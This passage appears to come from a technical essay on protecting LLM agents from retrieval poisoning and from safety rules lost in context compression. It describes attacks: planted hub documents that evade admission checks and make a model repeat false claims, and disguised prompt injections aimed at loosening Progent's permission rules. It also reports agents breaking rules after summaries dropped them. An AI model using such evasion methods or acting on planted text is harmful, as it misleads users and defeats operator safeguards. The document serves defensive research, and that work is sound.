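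Harmless documents can also push planted ones off the alert list. In one test, 10 planted hubs aimed at a single topic competed with 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries. The tool had room for 10 alerts, and all of them went to harmless hubs. It found every planted hub when the researchers ran only queries on the targeted topic, but an operator would have to know which topic to check.

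The tool also ran on a million ordinary web passages with nothing planted. A review budget of 0.1% would give reviewers 1,000 passages, all false alarms. These all scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17, so a fixed cutoff could remove most of the review work. But those hubs came from other, much smaller collections, and the gap might be different in a single large collection. Habler and colleagues list attacks that affect few queries as a limitation.

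### Checking documents before they enter the index

A periodic scan leaves a new hub free to do harm until the next scan. In June 2026, Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, proposed applying the count before a document becomes searchable. The software keeps a set of M test queries and records the score of the kth-best document for each. A new document would enter a query's top k if it beat that score. Its hub score is

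h = (number of test queries whose top k it would enter) / M

If h reaches a threshold, the document goes into quarantine for review. The researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary documents. With 5,571 test queries and a collection of 100,000 documents, it corresponded to about four test queries. The check took up about 3% of the time needed to add a document.

The check caught every hub built to appear for all kinds of query, and every topic-specific hub in the main test. These hubs were lists of numbers with no text behind them. It caught an average of 91% of hubs made from real but meaningless text, ranging from 79% to 100% over five runs. Glossaries and overviews, which might resemble hubs, set off false alarms 1.1% of the time.

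The check also flagged 86% of the natural hubs, the 1,000 documents that the search already returned most often. These are hubs by the same measure as the planted documents, so a better threshold would not separate the two groups. The natural hubs may also be the documents that users need most. If an operator discarded everything in quarantine, the flagged hubs would disappear from search results, which is the harm the check should prevent. Knowing who supplied a document could help reviewers, but the count does not include that information.

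### The limit on checks at admission

The June proposal explicitly left out attacks that use several documents against one question. In August, Pathak and Sharma (2026) showed in *Coverage Is Not Containment* that such an attack defeats their own check. They planted ten documents that were close to one question but appeared for few other queries. With k = 10, these documents filled nearly every place in that question's results, and each passed the check.

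The attack also worked with ordinary sentences. In a complete system with Qwen2.5-7B writing the answers, ten planted documents that combined the question's wording with a false claim made the model repeat the claim in 88% of cases, compared with none without them. The planted documents had a median perplexity of 33, slightly below the 41 of normal documents, and a perplexity filter flagged none of them. They filled the whole list of search results, so the 88% reflects both starvation and contamination.

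Checking documents in groups helped. One check flagged documents that arrived together and closely resembled each other. It caught every simple attack, but the attacker could avoid it by making the documents less alike. A second check flagged documents that would appear for the same test queries. With both checks in place, an attacker who adapted to them still took an average of 4.5 of the 10 places. Tightening the thresholds did not reduce this, even when the false alarm rate reached 10%. The 88% figure comes from the test with only the original check, so it does not show how much harm would remain with the group checks.

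Pathak and Sharma then derived a limit for a whole class of checks. A check in this class sees only the embeddings of the documents that arrive together and a fixed set of test queries. It does not know who supplied the documents or what users will ask later. The comparison is between attack batches and legitimate batches of the same size, and the limit is

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ D

D is the total variation distance between the distributions of attack batches and legitimate batches. It is the largest possible difference, over all yes-or-no tests, between the share of attack batches a test flags and the share of legitimate batches it flags. D is 1 if the two distributions never overlap and 0 if they are identical.

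A check's verdict depends only on the embeddings and the test queries, whatever calculations it performs, so the check is one of the yes-or-no tests that define D. Its detection rate therefore can't exceed its false alarm rate by more than D. If D were 0.03, for example, a check with a false alarm rate of 1% could catch at most 4% of attacks. The attacker controls the spacing between the documents and would choose the spacing that makes D smallest.

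The inequality always holds, but it restricts a defender only if D is small, which has to be measured. To estimate D, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using every measurement they thought an admission check could make. When the legitimate batches lay in the same region as the attacks, its AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on a realistic mix of uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks.

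This is good evidence that D is near zero, but not proof, because D depends on the best possible test and a better classifier may exist. The legitimate batches in the comparison were also partly artificial. The researchers took groups of real documents on one topic and moved their embeddings to the region where the attacks lay, to represent specialised uploads that the test queries cover poorly. The same classifier perfectly separated the attacks from real groups whose embeddings had not been moved. The limit therefore matters most in collections that often receive genuine specialised uploads of this kind. Where such uploads are rare, an operator could send everything in that region to a reviewer with few false alarms.

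The result covers only search in which each document has a single embedding. The attack worked with five embedding models, keeping 7.6 to 9.3 of the 10 places despite the combined checks. With one of those models, only 9% of single planted documents got in, but groups of them took the most places. An operator who tested the check one document at a time would have rated that model the safest.

### Majorities and demand

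Checks that run after the search can use more information, but some fail when the attacker's documents fill most of the results. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer the question from each retrieved document separately. It then finds the largest group of documents whose answers do not contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and passes only that group on. Its main guarantee assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, or two out of ten. Even with perfect detection of contradictions, the guarantee would require the attacker to control fewer than half. If five of the attacker's documents carry no instruction, agree with each other and fill a list of five, they are the largest consistent group, because the check never sees the documents they pushed out.

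Pathak and Sharma's August paper proposes checking which queries return the new documents instead. Legitimate new documents on a topic should appear for many different questions about it, whereas their attack documents appeared almost only for the targeted question. Their detector flags a query if recently added documents dominate its results and hardly any other queries return them. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate new uploads, it caught every attack with a false alarm rate of 1%. The detector avoids the limit on admission checks because it uses information from real queries, which those checks don't have.

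The attacker in that test had not prepared for the detector. An attacker could add documents slowly, so that they no longer count as recent, or send fake queries to create apparent demand. Targeting a popular question would also help, because many people would then retrieve the planted documents. The detector needs a log of recent queries and the date each document entered the index. It works only once the documents are searchable, so the first people to ask the chosen question may get the attacker's results before anyone receives an alert.

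## Checking what was removed and enforcing rules outside the context

Software can tell whether a selection step has removed something only by comparing the text from before the step with the text after it. The program that runs the agent has both, because it passes the history to the summariser and receives the summary.

Ordinary logs record prompts and tool calls but not what each of these steps dropped. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose keeping a record of every step that moves or rewrites an agent's text. Each record contains hashes (short fingerprints that change if the text changes) of the step's input and output, a list of the rules that should have survived, and a pointer to the full transcript. The agent cannot write to the log of these records, and each entry includes the hash of the previous one, which exposes later tampering.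 In 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults, the records revealed violations that logs of tool calls did not show. The checks that needed no language model took microseconds.

### Whether a rule arrives in working order

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, May 2026) defines the property such a check should test for, called policy-carriage integrity. It requires that every applicable trusted rule be in the text the model reads when it acts, and that the rule still apply to the same people, objects and conditions. A paraphrase is acceptable if it allows and forbids the same actions.

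A rule can fail this test in three ways. In eviction, the rule is gone. In aliasing, a weaker version survives, as when a summary turns the ban on outside email into advice to be careful with outside email. In binding instability, the words survive but refer to something else. For example, "don't delete that folder" changes meaning if the summary puts it after a sentence about a different folder. A search for the rule's exact words would catch the eviction but miss the change of folder.

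Santos-Grueiro's original remedy, SafeContext, sorts incoming text into rules and data before allocating context space, and reserves part of that space for the rules. As the history grows, it repeats short reminders near the final request. It also checks that each rule still names the right actor, action and object. The reserved space serves the same purpose as Chen's Constraint Pinning, which was developed independently.

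The results were modest. Santos-Grueiro tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and limited the whole prompt to 260 tokens so that rules and data competed for space. When the software cut off old text, about 2.7% of answers followed every rule. Reserved space and reminders raised this to 6.1%, and the average share of rules followed rose 18 percentage points. Compared with a well-structured summary, SafeContext produced the same share of fully compliant answers, but the average share of rules followed was 6 percentage points higher.

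In a test with more realistic tool outputs, one of these models broke rules in 69% of cases with simple truncation, 65% with structured summaries and 64% with SafeContext added. Chen's agents never broke a pinned rule in the main tests. The difference may come from the small models, the tiny budget and the need to follow several rules at once. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model will follow a rule just because the rule is in the prompt.

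Removing a rule does not guarantee a violation either. In a later set of 90 runs, the software removed or damaged the rule in all 20 cases meant to lose it, yet no run produced an unsafe action. The tool descriptions hinted at the policy in every run, which may have been enough to prevent one. Checking whether a rule survives therefore measures only exposure to harm.

### Stopping when the rules do not fit

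A later version of *Ghost in the Context* replaces SafeContext with ControlCapsule. Rules come from a registry outside the conversation, so a document labeled as a system policy is still treated as data. The software selects the rules that could apply to the next action and puts them into the prompt before anything else. If the rules don't fit in the space reserved for them, the software does not call the model. It can then split the task, request more space, refer the decision to a person or block actions that affect the outside world.

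Santos-Grueiro tested this choice on 48 cases, many of which had more rules than the budget could hold.

| Method | Stopped | Called the model with rules missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the applicable rules as far as they fit | 0 | 25 |
| The same, with extra budget | 0 | 20 |
| Repeat the applicable rules, but first check that they fit | 25 | 0 |
| Repeat every rule, but first check that they fit | 48 | 0 |
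| ControlCapsule, compact wording | 27 | 0 |

The difference in results came from checking for space, and extra budget did not replace that check. But software required to repeat every rule stopped in all 48 cases, although the applicable rules would have fitted in 23 of them. ControlCapsule stopped twice when the plain text of the rules would have fitted, because its own format takes up space. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims no advantage for ControlCapsule over repeating the applicable rules after checking that they fit.

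An attacker who floods the agent with text should not be able to trigger these stops, since outside text counts only against the separate data budget. The separation also matters in existing agent toolkits. Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two of them, AutoGen and OpenHands. Rules in the system message survived at every level of pressure on the budget. When the same rules were ordinary messages, one of AutoGen's history managers kept 15% of them at the lowest pressure and none at higher levels. OpenHands kept all of them up to a certain level of pressure and none beyond it.

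### Looking for a known rule

A survival check takes a list of required rules and looks for each one after the selection step. The simplest version searches for the exact words. It takes almost no compute and suits file names, order numbers and rules that the software has inserted word for word. Shah and Kathrotia recommend it for identifiers.

Checking for a rule's exact words works poorly on summaries because they reword things. The check raises a false alarm if "never send email outside the company" becomes "internal recipients only". It also passes a summary that says the rule "never send email outside the company" has expired, because the words are still there.

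A language model can judge the meaning instead. Salle and colleagues gave their judge only the summary and the list of constraints, and asked whether an agent working from the summary alone would still follow each one. The judge labeled each constraint preserved, dropped or contradicted. Software can put a dropped constraint back, but if the summary contradicts the constraint, the software should also remove the false statement, because Chu found that a correction placed after a false approval only partly overrode the approval.

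Judges often disagree about whether a summary dropped a rule. When Chen had three models judge the same 81 summaries, pairs of judges agreed on 62% to 83% of them. One judge labelled every rule as dropped, so its verdicts were useless as a measurement. A simple keyword check agreed with Chen's main judge in 83% of the episodes that both covered. Agents broke the rule in 1% of the episodes where the keyword check found it in the summary and in 43% of those where the check did not, so even a crude check can identify most of the dangerous summaries.

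A model judge requires an extra call for each summary, and it reads text that an attacker may have influenced. Shah and Kathrotia limit this risk by taking the rules from the user's own messages, as Wang and colleagues' extractor does, before any outside text arrives. The judge reports whether each rule is still in the summary, and ordinary code blocks or repairs the summary if any are missing. An attacker could still try to mislead the judge about a particular rule. Saving the judge's prompt and answer lets someone discover this later but does not prevent it.

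### What a false alarm costs

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 summaries, of which 300 have lost a rule. The check catches 90% of the losses and has a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lost | 270 | 30 |
| Rule kept | 35 | 665 |

When an alarm goes off, the software only needs to put the rule back, and repeating a rule that is already there does little harm. Chen's pinned rule took about 47 tokens, so the 35 needless repairs would add about 1,600 tokens across all 1,000 summaries. If the software blocked the request instead, 35 users would lose legitimate work.

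The benefit depends on what the agents do next. If a forbidden request followed every summary, 300 lost rules would lead to about 114 violations at Chen's rate of 38%. Reducing the losses to 30 would leave about 11 violations, assuming agents obey the restored rules. That assumption is optimistic for some tasks, since the agent in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues sometimes deleted emails even after the rule had been restored.

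The check is also useful when losses are rare, because each repair uses few tokens. If only 10 of the 1,000 summaries had lost a rule, the check would catch 9 and raise about 50 false alarms. More than four in five alarms would be wrong, which would be intolerable for a filter that blocks requests but here would add about 2,300 tokens.

For one short rule, the operator may not need the survival check. Repeating the rule after every summary would use 47,000 tokens per 1,000 summaries and would restore the rule every time a summary dropped it. A model judge would probably use more tokens just to read the summaries. The check is more useful when there are many rules, or for testing whether the software that reinserts them works.

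### Evidence that nobody listed

These checks work because somebody knew the rule before the selection step. But until the employee asks about the late-delivery clause in the supplier's contract, it is one sentence among thousands, and nobody has listed it as essential. A judge would have to decide whether anything important is missing, which is a more open question.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are bad at identifying omitted text, especially when little is missing. Putting a placeholder at each gap improved their performance substantially. The paper suggests that attention has difficulty representing an absence because deleted text leaves no tokens to attend to.

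In a more recent medical study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined software that listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes. They made flawed copies of good notes by removing a known fact or by adding or altering one, then gave eight versions of a model judge the transcript and the note. The score measured how often a judge ranked the flawed copy below the good one, with 50% equal to chance. The judges scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

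In practice, a judge receives one note and has no good copy to compare it with. Under that condition, the best of the eight designs caught 8.3% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of complete ones. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation did not produce a usable detector. A Gemini judge did better, catching about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms, but it too was much weaker on omissions than on additions.

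The remedy was to replace the open question with a list of facts to check. In one method, a model extracted the facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and each fact was then checked against the note. This caught 24.6% of notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. The first method and the best ordinary judge disagreed about ten notes, and a physician who co-wrote the study agreed with the method on all ten.

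These rates are far below the 90% in the example, even though the transcript was available and the facts came from a single consultation. The task is difficult partly because a summary is supposed to leave things out. A cruder version of the method listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no real note includes them all. A standing rule is easier to check in this respect because the operator wants every summary to keep it.

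Repair is also harder. Restoring all the missing facts would undo the compression, so the software has to select the important ones. With retrieval, the list would have to cover the whole archive. Hub counts need no list, but they only detect documents that take up space in the results of many different searches.

### Running the request twice

In a paired run, which needs no list, the software runs the same request on the full text and on the shortened text, then compares the results. If the assistant quotes the late-delivery clause from the full text but reports that the shortened contract has no such clause, compression probably removed it.

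Researchers use paired runs mainly to find the cause of a failure. Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary that lacked the rule, and the agent broke the rule in 60% of episodes. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the agent never broke it. Chen also swapped summaries between models. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who saw only the final violations might have replaced the agent's model and kept the summariser that caused them.

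A comparison also needs a baseline, because a model may do the right thing by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate what they call effective retention:

effective retention = (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀)

Here c is the rate at which the model follows the rule after compaction. The rate c₀ is measured on the full history with the rule left out from the start, and c₁ on a summary with the rule added at the end. Suppose the model chooses the compliant answer 50% of the time without the rule, 90% with the rule added and 58% after ordinary compaction. Effective retention is then (58 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 20%. The raw rate of 58% would greatly overstate how well the summary preserved the rule.

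A paired run is hard to use as a live check because it processes the long prompt that compression was meant to avoid. An operator could run it only on a sample of requests or on important ones. The software must also prevent the second run from repeating actions, such as sending an email. Models vary from run to run, so one different answer is weak evidence. After a long session, the full history may no longer fit in the model's context. Wang and colleagues could not calculate effective retention for their 220,000-token histories because the uncompacted text was too long for their test model.

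A paired run also detects a loss only if the chosen request exposes it. If the employee asks only for the delivery date, the answer will be the same whether or not the ban on outside email was removed.

The software can repeat the search without a suspect document and check which passage takes its place. This takes little compute because no model has to write an answer. If the passage that moves up contains the late-delivery clause, the suspect document had displaced it. But removing one document may reveal little when an attacker has planted several, because another planted document could move up and those that remain could still produce the same false answer. Testing every combination of ten retrieved documents would take 1,023 extra runs. The experiments described earlier used comparisons of this kind to measure attacks, but there seems to be no published detection rate or false alarm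 rate for their use as a routine check on suspect documents.

### Using the agent's next steps as the test

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) runs the comparison more efficiently for compacted histories. Normally the agent waits while the summariser works, but in Slipstream it continues with the full history, usually for two to four steps. These steps show which information the agent needed, and the summary could not have influenced them.

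A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints that the agent used in those steps, and whether it supports the same plan. If the judge scores the summary at least 7 out of 10, the agent switches to it and keeps the steps it has just completed. Otherwise the software repairs the summary using the judge's explanation of what is missing. This partly solves the problem of unlisted evidence, because the agent's own work produces the list.

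The researchers compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction on two open models and three compaction thresholds for each task.

| | BrowseComp (web research) | SWE-bench Verified (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in tasks solved | 1.3 to 4.6 points | 2.6 to 8.8 points |
| Summaries rejected | 1.0–3.5% | 5.4–8.5% |
| Average steps available for the check | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| First errors that appeared within those steps | 100% | 88% |

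Total time per task fell by 11% to 40% because the agent no longer waited for the summariser. Judging and repairs took less than 1% of that total. Letting the agent continue without judging the summary saved time but did not improve accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the check. Much smaller judges kept most of the benefit.

Slipstream can miss the loss of anything the agent does not need in the next few steps. On coding tasks, 12% of the errors first appeared after the check had ended, and a standing rule may not become relevant until much later. Slipstream might have caught the loss of Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval, since an agent tidying an inbox would have had to consider it at once. But an assistant reading a contract has no reason to consider the ban on outside email until somebody asks it to send one.

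Slipstream's experiments measured task success and did not test safety rules or attacks. The comparison also assumes that the agent behaves well when it has the full history. If a planted instruction has already misled the agent, the judge will check whether the summary preserves the attacker's plan. Slipstream is therefore best used to protect the evidence needed for current work, with rules kept in a separate list.

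### Planted markers

Another idea is to plant a unique string next to an important passage and look for it after the selection step. If the string is missing, the passage may be missing too. The search is exact and takes almost no compute. Unlike a survival check, it does not need a judge to recognise a paraphrase.

However, the marker and the passage may not be kept or removed together. A random string has high surprisal, so a compressor that keeps surprising tokens might keep the marker and delete the ban beside it. A summariser might instead paraphrase the ban and drop the marker because it looks meaningless.

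This use of markers seems to be untested. The nearest evidence comes from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which planted visible strings, called canaries, in web content to trace AI agents back to their owners. Ordinary software for cleaning web pages kept almost all of the paper's reported canaries. When a language model extracted the content, each canary survived more than 60% of the time. That is enough to trace an agent that visits repeatedly, but a marker that disappears in up to 40% of cases would cause many false alarms if the passage beside it survived. Rewording the text, as summaries often do, also destroyed the match while keeping the meaning.

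*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) detects leaks by hiding canary strings among the documents and raising an alarm if one appears in the model's output. Because the alarm depends on a string being present, it does not detect deletions.

Markers should be more reliable when a step keeps or drops whole passages, because numbered sections would show a gap if the software removed one. But the software can already get the same information by comparing section identifiers before and after the cut. The numbers might still help the main model. *AbsenceBench* found that visible gaps made omissions easier to spot, though it did not test agents reading their own histories.

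### Permission rules in ordinary code

All these checks try to keep the right text in front of the model. An operator can also enforce a rule at the moment the agent acts. The ban on outside email becomes a line of code:

block send_email if the recipient's address is outside the company

The code checks the address in the tool call and doesn't use the model's context. It blocks the email even if a summary omitted the rule, the model's cache dropped it, or the model ignored it.

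*Progent* (2025) describes a system of this kind. Its rules allow or forbid particular tools and can set conditions on their arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. They can also specify what happens after a refusal. A language model can write rules for each request, so that an agent asked to read a calendar cannot transfer money. The model can also update the rules as the work proceeds.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues independently tested Progent on three of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules, and averaged the results of three runs. The last column shows the results for an attack that disguised the harmful action as a routine, approved step to try to get the model updating the rules to permit it.

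| Application | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with Progent | Disguised attack with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

With the protection, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls, mostly to write and update the rules. In Slack, completed tasks fell by more than half, so attacks there may have fallen partly because the agent was less capable overall. That can't explain the banking result, where attacks fell by 90% and the completion rate stayed at 31.9%.

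The disguised attack did not beat Progent, but it was a single handwritten design, and its softer wording may also have been less persuasive to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work in which attackers adapted to each of twelve other defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Those attackers searched much harder for a weakness, so the comparison is only weak evidence that rules enforced in code are harder to beat than a detector.

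The weak agent also limits what the test can show, because it ignored every injection in the office tasks even with no defence. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) let four models manage their own permissions and found that attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average when the agents decided step by step, and 79% when they planned first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, apparently because they were better at following complex instructions. A stronger agent would therefore give Progent a harder test and show why the limits should not depend on the agent's own judgement.

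All the attacks on Progent contained readable commands, and none of the tests removed a rule from the agent's context. The case for using permission rules against lost instructions therefore rests on their design: code that never reads the context can't be affected by what is missing from it. This holds only for fixed rules. If a language model writes the rules after a summary has dropped the ban, it can't include the ban in them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen the limits when a tool's output contains hostile text, and that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand. For a ban that should always apply, a short handwritten rule that no model can change seems the safest choice, and it adds no model calls.

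Some instructions are easier to turn into code than others. Among the soft rules in Chen's benchmark, software can check an email domain, a spending limit or a deployment region directly from the tool call. An English-only rule needs a language check, and a ban on sending status reports by email requires someone to define a status report. Yue's rule depended on her approval, so code could enforce it by refusing every deletion until the user approves it through a separate button. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing approvals where the agent cannot edit them and counting how often the agent has used each one, so that an old approval does not authorise a new deletion.

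Santos-Grueiro points out that even with a perfect permission rule, the model and any person reviewing its proposals may still be deciding without the rule that should govern the decision. An agent that no longer has the ban in its context may keep proposing outside emails, or find a permitted action that defeats the ban's purpose. Keeping the rule in the prompt as well avoids some of this and adds little overhead.

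Permission rules also don't prevent harm caused by what the assistant writes. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. If edits to a product page make a compressor drop a rival's best feature, the assistant can recommend the wrong product without calling a forbidden tool. If planted documents push the late-delivery clause out of the search results, the assistant may tell the employee that the contract has no such clause and send that answer to a colleague whose address is on the approved list.
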